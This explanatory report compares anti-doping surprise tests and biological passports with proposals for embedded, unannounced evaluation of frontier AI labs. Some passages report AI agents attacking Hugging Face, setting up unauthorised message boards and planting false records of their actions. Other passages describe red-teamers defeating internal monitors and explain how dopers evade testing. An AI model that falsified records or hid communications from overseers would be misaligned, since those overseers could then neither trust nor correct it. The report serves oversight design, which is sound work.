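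Late, missing or inaccurate information can count as a filing failure. Filing failures and missed tests are both whereabouts failures, and any three within twelve months are a violation for an athlete in the registered pool. Two missed tests and one filing failure would be enough, even if every sample was clean. ITA reviewed 827 possible whereabouts failures in 2024. It recorded 437, passed 77 to national agencies and dismissed 313 after hearing an explanation. With so many innocent or excusable cases, a ban for a single absence would be hard to justify.

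*Upcoming changes to the World Anti-Doping Code*, a July 2026 guide from the Athletics Integrity Unit, which runs tests in athletics, describes three changes that athletes have asked about in particular. Athletes must now file a main training location, though not the time they will be there. The testing officer will normally phone the athlete in the last five minutes of the slot. Nobody may take a blood sample until 60 minutes after the athlete stops exercising, and the athlete stays under observation during that time.

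The training address should make tests harder to predict, because it gives testers another place to look. The phone call, however, makes them slightly less of a surprise. It protects athletes from missing a test because of an unanswered doorbell, but Whetton thought a few minutes' warning was all a cheat needed. The Standard partly deals with this by letting the organisation tell an officer not to call, for instance when it has received a tip.

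### The odds of catching someone

A simple formula shows how much surprise is worth. Suppose that an athlete's doping is detectable on D days of the year, and that testers come without notice on k days chosen at random. Each test has a D/365 chance of falling on a detectable day, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − D/365) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

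1 − (1 − D/365)^k

With D at 30, six tests have about a 40% chance of catching the athlete and twelve have about 64%.

| Surprise tests in a year | Detectable on 10 days | Detectable on 30 days | Detectable on 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 23% | 47% |
| 6 | 15% | 40% | 72% |
| 12 | 28% | 64% | 92% |

A steroid that stays detectable for 28 days after a six-week course can be detected for 70 days in total, the figure in the last column. The minimum of three planned tests would catch that athlete nearly half the time. Dopers respond by shortening the detectable period. *Anti-Dope Testing in Sport*, a 2012 overview by Bowers, a scientist at the US agency, reports that athletes switched to smaller, more frequent doses of EPO injected into a vein after laboratories developed a urine test for it. An athlete who gets down to 10 detectable days has a 92% chance of escaping three tests.

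Each extra test also adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. If doping is detectable on 30 days a year, a 95% chance of catching the athlete would take 35 tests a year. But athletes who dope usually do so for more than one season. Six tests a year over a four-year Olympic cycle would have about an 87% chance of catching the same athlete, if the pattern of use stayed the same.

The effect of advance notice depends on what the athlete can do with it. If a long-lasting steroid keeps an athlete detectable for 30 days in a row, two days' notice removes only the last two of those days, and six tests still have about a 38% chance of catching the athlete. If the 30 days come from fifteen separate doses that each clear within two days, the athlete stops when the warning comes, and the chance falls to zero however many tests there are. Notice also lets an athlete defeat any urine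 test by using a catheter to fill the bladder with clean urine. If only 16% of tests come without notice, as in the British figures for 1994, and all the others are useless, the chance for six tests drops from 40% to about 8%.

Unannounced tests are less effective if athletes can guess when testers are likely to come. Suppose that guessing makes each test only a third as likely to fall on one of the 30 days when doping is detectable. Twelve tests would then have a 28% chance of at least one hit, which is worse than six random tests. Good targeting has the opposite effect. If testers know enough about an athlete's training to double the chance of a hit on each visit, six tests have a 66% chance of at least one hit, slightly better than twelve random tests.

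The daily slot could make testing predictable. An athlete could always choose 6 to 7 a.m. and, just afterwards, take a small dose of a drug that clears in 20 hours. Testers who came only during the slot would never catch this athlete, but an afternoon visit to the training ground could. Attempts outside the slot therefore matter more than their small number suggests. Doping at night is harder to catch because testers normally stay away between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

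**Absence.** The formula also assumes that the athlete is present for every test. Under the three-strikes rule, which protects forgetful athletes, a doper with a clean record could hide from the first two tests that fell on detectable days. To catch the doper, testers would then have to come on at least three detectable days in the same year. With 30 detectable days, the chance of that is only about 1% for six random tests and 7% for twelve. The doper's real advantage is smaller, because an honest mistake uses up one of the two permitted absences and repeated absences are a reason to test more often.

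All these figures assume that the laboratory never misses a drug on a day when it is detectable, so they are upper limits for the tests they describe. They also leave out deterrence. Bowers considers it an important part of the system that athletes believe a tester might come, and test results don't show how many stop doping for that reason.

### The privacy objection

Surprise tests depend on athletes telling an authority where they will be every day, including on holiday and when they are ill. According to *The legality of the anti-doping whereabouts rules*, football's governing bodies FIFA and UEFA complained about the stricter whereabouts rules of 2009 and rejected individual filing. In the same year, 65 Belgian athletes brought an unsuccessful legal challenge on privacy grounds.

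Five French players' unions and associations, 99 professional footballers, rugby, handball and basketball players, and the cyclist Jeannie Longo, who said she had taken more than 1,200 drug tests in her career, challenged the French version of the rules on unannounced testing. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *National Federation of Sportspersons' Associations and Unions (FNASS) and Others v. France* (2018) sets out their arguments. They called the system "particularly intrusive" because testers could arrive without notice between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., even when the athletes were on leave and had no obligations to their clubs. They also argued that having to announce their plans in advance interfered with family life and freedom of movement.

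France's highest administrative court rejected some of the athletes' claims in 2011. It reasoned that some drugs are detectable only briefly but have lasting effects, so effective tests must be unannounced, and testers must know where to find athletes. In January 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the rules did not violate the right to respect for private and family life. The court recognised that the rules affected the athletes' private lives. But according to ECHRCaseLaw's summary, it thought weaker rules would increase the dangers of doping to the health of professionals and amateurs, and would go against a European and international consensus. Van de Graaf (2018), a legal researcher at Ghent University, likewise writes that the court found a serious intrusion justified by the public interest.

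The French rules had limits, so it is risky to read the judgment as approval for any amount of monitoring. They applied only to athletes in the national agency's testing pool, and they restricted the hours and places of testing. The agency placed athletes in the pool for a year at a time but could renew the year. One of the players, Da Silva, complained in 2013 that a further extension would bring his total to five years, although he had never missed a test or received a warning. He wrote that his children often saw inspectors at the door at 6 a.m. and that testing the same person for so long was not an effective way to fight doping. In autumn 2014 the agency removed him and four other players from the pool at their request, because they had been in it for four years.

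## Letting evaluators choose when to test a model

Surprise matters in anti-doping tests because athletes who are warned can change the result. Whether evaluators of AI models need the same surprise depends on what a frontier developer could change if it knew the test date.

### What a warning lets a developer change

Unannounced tests are much more useful for showing evaluators a developer's ordinary practices than for protecting the choice of checkpoint or the content of the test.

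A few days' notice of a test is of little use to a developer, because a saved checkpoint's weights don't change. The developer could still gain an advantage by choosing which checkpoint to hand over. Evaluators could prevent this without a surprise test by waiting until the end of a quarter and picking at random from all the checkpoints saved during it. Doping officers can't do the same, because they can't collect a urine sample from an earlier date. The method works only if the developer keeps its checkpoints and can prove that the copy it supplies is genuine.

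A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to pass or fail it. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, and the date of the test hardly matters. An evaluator could announce a private test a year ahead and lose little, but a surprise test might use published questions that are already in the model's training data.

**Ordinary practices** include whether monitors cover all of the company's internal AI agents, how quickly staff respond to an alert, which systems the agents can reach, and whether safeguards are on. A developer can change many of these within minutes and change them back once the evaluators leave, and staff can be more careful for a week. These practices are the closest AI equivalent of a drug that clears the body overnight, so advance warning could make a test worthless.

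Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Those controls also matter for models that customers never see. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. A rule that tied outside testing to product launches would not have covered that model.

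Reliable records can sometimes replace unannounced tests. If a system logs every change to a safeguard and nobody can edit the log, an evaluator who arrives in June can still see that the safeguard was off in April. But models may falsify records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents planted false records of some actions in over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face incident. All the cases METR found were small-scale tests. Unannounced tests are therefore most useful for checking things that a developer can change quickly without leaving a trustworthy record.

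### Four ways to set the date

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how embedded assessments, which give evaluators employee-like access, could work. If evaluators can't be at the developer all the time, someone has to decide when they visit.

| Timing | What sets the date | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer's discretion, case by case | Easy to arrange, so useful for pilots | Developers may invite evaluators when they expect good results |
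| Periodic | A fixed schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results over time and check earlier repairs | The developer can prepare |
| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a serious incident or a change to monitoring | Evaluators come when the risk has changed | Often only the developer can see the trigger |
| Unannounced | The evaluator's discretion, through random spot checks | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | Costly and hard to organise |

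Under the unannounced option, the developer would know the agreed period in which evaluators might come, but not the day. Charnock and colleagues see several benefits. Evaluators could be more confident that nobody had prepared the documents and systems for their visit. They could also check whether a planned review's conclusions still held some weeks later. A developer that might receive a visit on any day would have a reason to maintain good practices every day. Inspectors already make unannounced visits to nuclear sites, to food and drug manufacturers and, in Britain, to food businesses.

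Charnock and colleagues object to spot checks mostly on practical grounds. A developer may need time to vet the visitors, prepare computers, arrange supervision and open up its systems. Staff would have to drop other work at short notice, and the company might need to pause or modify a large training run. Developers may therefore refuse spot checks while the visits are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues also think surprise may add little when what is being tested is hard to manipulate in advance, as frozen weights are.

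They recommend periodic reviews, with extra visits after agreed events, for developers that can't yet host evaluators continuously. This interim arrangement leaves out spot checks, which looks like a gap. A developer can prepare for a periodic review, and an event-based review usually depends on the developer to report the event. If a safeguard lapsed between reviews and the developer didn't notice or didn't report it, neither kind of visit would be likely to reveal the lapse.

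Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be present continuously. They could then follow changes as they happen, look into an incident without negotiating a new agreement, and check months later that a repair still works. Other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. A US banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues think AI is advancing fast enough to justify the same treatment now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

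Continuous presence makes most surprise visits unnecessary, because an evaluator with a desk and a login can open a monitoring system on any day without telling anyone. Even so, employees who know they are being watched may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Evaluators who share an office with their hosts for months may also grow too close to them.

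### Finding a safeguard that is off for ten days

Suppose a safeguard is off for 10 days of a 90-day quarter, and anyone who checks it on one of those days will notice. An evaluator who checks on three random days has a probability of 1 − (8/9)^3, or about 30%, of finding the problem. If the developer knows the three dates and wants to hide the lapse, the probability falls to zero. The formula for random checks also gives the probability of testing a doping athlete on a day when the doping is detectable.

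More frequent checks help a lot, especially if the safeguard is off for ten days in a row.

| Checks in the quarter | Chance of finding one ten-day lapse | Chance of finding ten scattered days |
|---|---|---|
| 3, on random days | 30% | 30% |
| 13, on a random day of each week | 97% | 78% |
| Every day | 100% | 100% |

With fully random dates, an evaluator would need 26 checks, or about two a week, to have a 95% chance of finding the lapse. At that rate, it would be simpler to station the evaluator on site.

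A resident evaluator can still miss a fault by checking the wrong safeguard. Suppose the company has 30 safeguards, one of them is off for 10 days, and the resident checks one at random each day. The chance of checking the faulty one while it is off is 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%. Three surprise visits give about the same chance if the visitor checks all 30 safeguards each time, because the resident and the visitor each make 90 checks in the quarter.

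The resident's main advantage is that standing access allows automated checks. A program with permission to read the settings could check all 30 safeguards every hour and alert the evaluator when one is off. When a person has to do the checks, their order should be unpredictable, because a developer could learn to evade a resident who always checked the same system on Mondays.

These figures are based on an evaluator who knows what a working safeguard looks like. A one-day check can show that a known safeguard is off, but is much less likely to reveal a design flaw in a safeguard that is on. In the first embedded assessments, evaluators took weeks to find such flaws.

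### The first two embedded assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR said one was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that a visitor on a short spot check would have missed it.

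The assessment involved one person and covered only part of the monitoring, and METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for cases where a company declines to fix a problem.

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. This shows that a willing developer can get outsiders working on sensitive data quickly, which is relevant to the complaint that unannounced visits are too hard to organise. However, METR already had a long working relationship with OpenAI.

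OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it agreed with the evaluators on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, some weeks before the attack. An evaluator watching training at the time might have raised the alarm earlier, but METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended.

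Access was also limited in ways that had little to do with the agreement. The evaluators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't take it directly from the company's infrastructure. There was far too much to read, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents made mistakes that METR sometimes took a long time to notice.

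The visit was meant to last two days. METR began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited it back for two more two-day visits. By the end, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, covering the vast majority of the agents involved. METR said that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly. The first two days alone would therefore have produced a worse account of the incident, but METR had no right to the other four and got them because OpenAI offered them.

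METR and Redwood later returned to OpenAI for a longer exercise. In October 2026 METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses. Evaluators who had three weeks inside therefore found problems at both companies. Two cases can't show how common such weaknesses are, but they suggest that developers' own checks miss some that outsiders can find.

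### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slower AI development. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the promise includes "ongoing access", desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

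Anthropic started to carry out its promise a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

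*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. The reviewers could judge whether the report's reasoning held together, but they couldn't examine the systems it described. METR had agreed to the review before the new access began, and expects different terms in future.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour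 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

OpenAI says the assessors get access "based on what each evaluation needs". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. NPR reported that many safety researchers agreed (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Their criticism is fair with respect to the promise, because an employee in a similar job would have more than access to selected material for selected questions.

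The two companies also differ on timing. A team with ongoing access at Anthropic can decide each day what to examine. Apollo can do much the same at OpenAI for four months, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI knows when that period ends. METR can also set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. If OpenAI trained a second model in a riskier way, METR would have no standing basis for access to it.

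Neither company has granted a full access right, because each can end its voluntary programme. Amodei has since proposed that legislation should cover embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Standing access and a register of models

A doping officer can arrive without warning because the athlete has already accepted the rules, the officer has proof of authority, and the testing organisation knows where to find the athlete. Evaluators would need similar preparation before they could choose their own test dates.

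Evaluators should be vetted before they test a model, and the developer could have a say in the vetting. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send an inspector to a state's nuclear sites only if the state has accepted that inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could likewise approve a list of named evaluators once a year but have no say over which day they came.

The contract would also have to be in place. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as internal staff who do similar risk assessments, and anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. The developer should share that reason. They also recommend a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. For surprise checks, the contract would also need to let evaluators start work without asking.

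Evaluators need to try out their computers and accounts before the test. When METR began its work at OpenAI, safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Evaluators who have only one day need problems like these fixed before they start.

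Finally, evaluators need to know what exists. An athlete's whereabouts filing tells testers where to find one person, but a developer may have many models in training or in use among its staff, and outsiders may not have heard of most of them. A register of models could do the same job as the filing. This is an extrapolation from sport rather than an existing scheme, and the register would need to list at least:

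- every training run above an agreed size, with its start date and saved checkpoints;
- every model in internal use, with the teams and automated agents that use it;
- the tools, data and permissions available to each model;
- the monitors and safeguards that cover it, and every change to them.

Quarterly filings, as used in sport, would be too slow because developers often deploy new models internally and change their tools, so a register could be out of date within days. Companies have to track their computing power anyway, so software could probably fill in much of the register automatically. Event-based reviews would then depend less on the developer's judgement, because evaluators could see when a model had gained a new permission or lost a monitor.

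Developers could leave a training run off the register and keep it secret, whereas testers already know about a famous sprinter. To find omissions, evaluators could compare the register with records of computing use, the permissions of internal agents and what staff tell them. If thousands of chips had run for three weeks with no matching entry, the developer would have to explain the gap. An unexplained omission could count against the developer even if the missing model proved harmless, just as a filing failure counts against an athlete who has taken no banned drugs.

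The register would be commercially sensitive, because a competitor could learn from it how a company uses its computing power. Athletes send their whereabouts to an outside body, but a company could keep the register on its own machines and let evaluators read it there without taking a copy. The machines' activity logs would show which entries the evaluators had opened. If the people responsible for a safeguard could read those logs, they would know that a check was coming, so the logs should go to a separate security team.

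### Security, cost and interrupted training

**Security.** Giving an outside evaluator access to a model gives attackers another way in. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Hurel and colleagues (2026), warn that attackers who took over an evaluator's access might steal the model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. METR, an evaluator, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

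This risk is greatest with remote access, where a developer may have to send credentials over the internet to an organisation with weaker security than its own. On-site evaluators can use company devices in a locked room, with read-only access where that is enough. These precautions also work for surprise visits. Surprise adds the danger that staff in a hurry might admit an impostor or open up too many systems, but a list of approved names and accounts set up in advance would prevent most of these mistakes.

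Evaluators inside the building will also learn things by accident, perhaps by overhearing a conversation about a future product. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from unrelated work, screening what they take out, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival.

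Developers also worry that a published weakness will help attackers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI asks outside assessors for time to fix findings before publication. That request is sensible and compatible with unannounced tests, since a company can have several weeks' notice of a report without being told about the test in advance.

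Keeping evaluators at a developer continuously is expensive because it takes so much staff time. Six evaluators who stay for a 13-week quarter use 78 weeks of work, while three week-long surprise visits by two people would use six. Much of the developer's part is similar to taking on new employees, which it does routinely. Evaluators have the harder problem, because few organisations can do this work and people embedded at one company aren't testing another's models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so some evaluators may be shorter of people than of money.

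It might therefore make sense to place resident teams at the few companies that make the heaviest internal use of their most capable models, and to use random checks elsewhere. Developers should also weigh the cost of these checks against that of a serious incident. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

A large training run occupies a lot of expensive hardware, so a developer would have good reason to object if an evaluator could stop one without warning. But evaluators can see most of what they want without stopping the run. They can read logs and settings while training continues, and they can test a saved checkpoint on other machines. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, note that such tests can run alongside training and needn't delay a release. The tests still take computing power from other work, but an agreed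 quarterly allowance would limit the loss.

Live tests of monitors and safeguards are more disruptive because they may set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alerts. But staff who see the label know the alarm is a drill, so the test no longer measures how they would respond to a real one. One solution would be to show the label only to one or two senior people, who could call off the test if it caused trouble.

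A reasonable rule would therefore give evaluators a right to inspect at any time and a narrower right to interfere. They could read settings, logs and the register without notice, and copy checkpoints to test elsewhere on the developer's premises. Before a test that could disrupt a live system, they would tell those one or two people, but not the team whose work they were testing. They would need the developer's agreement to pause a training run.

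## Long-term profiles: the Athlete Biological Passport and a record for models

A surprise test shows what an athlete or a company is doing on one day. Since 2008, anti-doping officials have also compared athletes' test results with their own earlier ones. The Athlete Biological Passport records an athlete's blood and steroid values over years, and an unusual change can point to doping even if no laboratory has found a drug. An evaluator could keep a similar record of a frontier model's test results during training and from one version to the next. The main difficulty is that developers train models to change them, whereas an adult's blood should stay much the same.

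### From finding the drug to finding its effects

EPO makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. The cells live for about 120 days, but the drug disappears much sooner. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) used samples from a trial in which 48 trained cyclists received weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The standard urine test detected EPO in at least 95% of the users' samples from three to six days after an injection, but in only 18% after 12 days and none after 13.

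Athletes can blood-dope without drugs by having their own blood drawn, stored and put back before a race. Krumm, Botrè and colleagues (2022), in *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, write that such transfusions are traceable only through indirect markers. In 2006 Spanish police found bags of stored blood, along with EPO and steroids, in the Operación Puerto investigation. According to Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, the case made the weakness of direct tests public and turned attention to indirect ones.

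Sports bodies had already tried a crude indirect method, which was to set the same limit for every athlete of the same sex. For haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, the limit was 50% for men and 47% for women. This was unfair to some clean athletes, since about one in ten elite male rowers naturally has a haematocrit above 51%. It was also easy to exploit, because a male cyclist with a natural value of 42% could dope up to 49% and still pass.

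The passport replaced the common limit with a range for each athlete. Cycling introduced the blood version in 2008, and WADA adopted it in 2009. A version for steroids in urine followed in 2014. The best-known marker in the steroid version is the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone, epitestosterone, which is usually around 1 and rises when an athlete takes testosterone. WADA had treated any ratio above 4 as suspicious, but one genetic variant lowers the ratio considerably. Dragčević and colleagues cite a study that found the variant in 80% of Asian athletes and 7% of Caucasian ones. An athlete who has it could take testosterone and stay below 4, but the ratio would probably still change from earlier samples.

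### Blood markers and the OFF-score

The blood passport relies mainly on two measurements. One is haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, in grams per litre of blood. The other is the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, meaning young cells that have only recently left the bone marrow. The OFF-score combines them:

OFF-score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

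An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 and 1.0% reticulocytes has a score of 90. If she then takes EPO, her marrow speeds up, and a few weeks later she might have haemoglobin of 155 and 2.25% reticulocytes, which gives a score of 65. When she stops, she has more red cells than her body needs, so the marrow slows down. At haemoglobin of 165 and 0.4% reticulocytes, her score is about 127. The score is named after this "off" phase, when the drug has gone but its benefit remains. A transfusion has a similar effect.

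Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, followed ten elite male cyclists for a year. The riders' individual average OFF-scores ranged from 64 to 92. A score of 65 could therefore be normal for one rider and a sharp fall for another.

Small errors in handling a blood sample could look like doping, so WADA sets rules for collecting, transporting and testing it. The athlete must not exercise for two hours before giving blood and must sit for ten minutes first. The sample must stay cold in transit, and the laboratory measures it twice on a standard type of machine. In the passport's early days, according to Dragčević and colleagues, 5–8% of the samples that athletes disputed over differences in procedure were inadmissible.

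### A range for each athlete

The passport uses a Bayesian method, which *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* attributes to Sottas and colleagues. The method starts from what is normal in a population and gives more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate, so it can be used to assess both a first sample, when nothing is known about the athlete, and a twentieth.

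In this simplified example with invented figures, haemoglobin averages 148 among comparable athletes. Their personal averages have a standard deviation (SD) of 8, and one athlete's readings vary around his own average with an SD of 5. Both kinds of variation affect a first reading, so its total SD is √(8² + 5²), or 9.4. In a bell-shaped distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.58 SDs of the average, so the first upper limit is 148 + 2.58 × 9.4, or about 172.

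Five readings then average 142. The method estimates the athlete's true average by mixing his own results with the population's. The weight on his own is:

8² ÷ (8² + 5²/5) = 64 ÷ 69 ≈ 0.93

The estimated average is now 0.93 × 142 + 0.07 × 148, or about 142.4, with a variance of about 4.6. Adding the ordinary variance of a single reading, 25, gives an SD of √29.6, or 5.4. The new upper limit is 142.4 + 2.58 × 5.4, or about 156. A reading of 160 would have passed easily as a first sample but is now flagged.

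| Earlier readings, averaging 142 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 172 |
| 1 | 127 | 161 |
| 2 | 128 | 158 |
| 5 | 128 | 156 |
| 10 | 129 | 156 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first two readings. After that, the athlete's natural variation sets the width of the range, and more samples barely reduce it. The official model uses the same principle but also accounts for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and altitude.

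The method depends on the early readings being clean. If the athlete had been doping from the start and his first five readings had averaged 156, the upper limit would be about 169, and a reading of 160 would look normal.

### From a flag to a case

The software flags a reading when haemoglobin or the OFF-score falls outside the athlete's 99% range. The range has a specificity of 99%, meaning that 99% of clean samples fall inside it. Astolfi and colleagues report that anti-doping organisations collect more than 30,000 blood samples a year for the passport. If every athlete were clean, about 300 of those samples would still fall outside the range for any given marker by chance.

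A flag is therefore much weaker evidence than "99%" suggests. Suppose that one sample in ten comes from an athlete who is blood doping and that a tenth of those samples cross a limit. Among 30,000 samples, 300 from dopers and 270 from clean athletes would be flagged, so a flagged athlete would be only slightly more likely than not to be doping. Dragčević and colleagues list a scale on which 99.8% or more counts as "practically proved doping". That label would be right if the figure were the probability of doping, but if it is the specificity, 60 of 30,000 clean samples would reach the same level.

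WADA's system handles this problem by having people review a flag before it can lead to a charge. The flag goes to an Athlete Passport Management Unit, which runs the passport and can ask experts for an opinion. The experts compare the profile with the athlete's whereabouts, competitions and stays at altitude, and with the form filled in at each test, which covers details such as recent exercise, medicines and blood loss. The unit declares an adverse passport finding only if three independent experts, with all this information, agree that doping is the likely cause. It can also order more tests of the athlete, or ask experts about a profile that stays within its limits but looks odd.

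Heuberger and colleagues tested part of this process. Two specialists from the passport unit in Ghent each read 47 profiles without knowing who had received EPO. Each picked out 21 of the 23 users as positive or suspicious, and one of them also wrongly suspected one of the 24 cyclists on placebo. The urine test did much worse, detecting EPO in 64% of the users' samples. But the researchers chose when to take blood, and the doses were larger than careful athletes now use. The researchers also had to build their own version of the model because WADA's software was not available to them.

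By 2022 the passport had exposed more than 180 doping violations, according to Krumm and colleagues, or about 14 a year since 2009. They argue that it also deters doping. The passport helps testers choose whom to test, too. In cycling's first three years with it, 26 riders tested positive for EPO, and abnormal blood profiles had prompted 20 of those tests.

Results elsewhere have been more limited. *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* (Bækken, Holden and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5,516 Norwegian samples from 830 athletes between 2010 and 2019. The blood passport alone led to no findings of doping violations. That could mean that the athletes were clean, that the programme deterred doping or that it failed to detect it. In endurance sports, 44% of the athletes gave only one sample in the decade, so there was no personal history to compare it with. Athletes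 in the registered testing pool typically gave nine. But over 90% of the pool's samples were collected between 6 and 9 a.m. or between 6 and 11 p.m., which made the tests easier to predict.

Athletes have also disputed the experts' judgement. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, which takes the athlete's side, describes a passport with 43 valid samples. Two haemoglobin readings fell outside his personal limits, and a legal blood donation explained one of them. If each of 43 clean readings has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag on a single marker is about 35%, so one remaining outlier would be weak evidence by itself. The article's other defence, that every reading was normal for the population, is poor because the passport exists to find changes that population limits miss. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool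 for Anti-doping* (Puchowicz, Mizelman and colleagues, 2018) reports a broader complaint that the experts' reviews lack objectivity and transparency.

### Microdoses, mountains and hard training

The smaller EPO doses that athletes adopted to beat the urine test also help them evade the passport. In the example above, an athlete who averages 142 can rise almost 10%, to 156, without being flagged. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* (Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè, 2022) compares 43 studies of EPO and altitude. In one, researchers gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO twice a week for eight weeks. Their haemoglobin rose by 6.4%, and the passport flagged none of them.

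Altitude training is legal and has similar effects, because thin air makes the body produce more of its own EPO. Across the altitude-training studies in the review, haemoglobin rose by about 7% on average. Several of these studies checked passports and typically found abnormal values in about a third of the athletes, though the figure was 64% in one group of 14 runners. The protocols differed, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the passport flagged legal mountain camps more often than this microdosing. Experts can excuse a flag if they know about the camp, but an athlete could also take small doses there and attribute the abnormal values to altitude.

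Hard training causes less trouble. It dilutes the haemoglobin by increasing the watery part of the blood. Astolfi and colleagues found lower haemoglobin after five days of heavier training, but all ten riders stayed within their personal limits all year. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such influences, also calls the limits "rather robust". Puchowicz and colleagues point out that athletes can also dilute their blood deliberately by drinking a lot of water.

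No setting of the limits solves both problems. Wider ranges would protect athletes who train at altitude but let more microdosing through, and narrower ones would do the reverse. Better markers could help. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* reports nine genes whose activity changed during and after microdosing in 14 trained people, but that is a small group to base a test for elite athletes on.

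### A record for models

The equivalent for AI would be a fixed, secret set of tests that an evaluator runs on every checkpoint the developer saves, then on the released model and its successors. An unexplained drop or jump in scores would trigger an inquiry. This proposal is based on the passport, but it fits Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that embedded evaluators look for deception and other worrying behaviour throughout a model's lifecycle.

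Comparing a model only before and after a stage of training can miss changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracks signs of instrumental convergence in OLMo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. Instrumental convergence is the tendency to seek things such as resources or survival because they help with almost any goal. These signs increased early in a stage of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and then fell below their starting level, so the first and last checkpoints alone would have shown only a decline.

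The record would need several kinds of marker:

- success at dangerous tasks, such as hacking;
- success at harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as ordinary programming;
- how often the model refuses;
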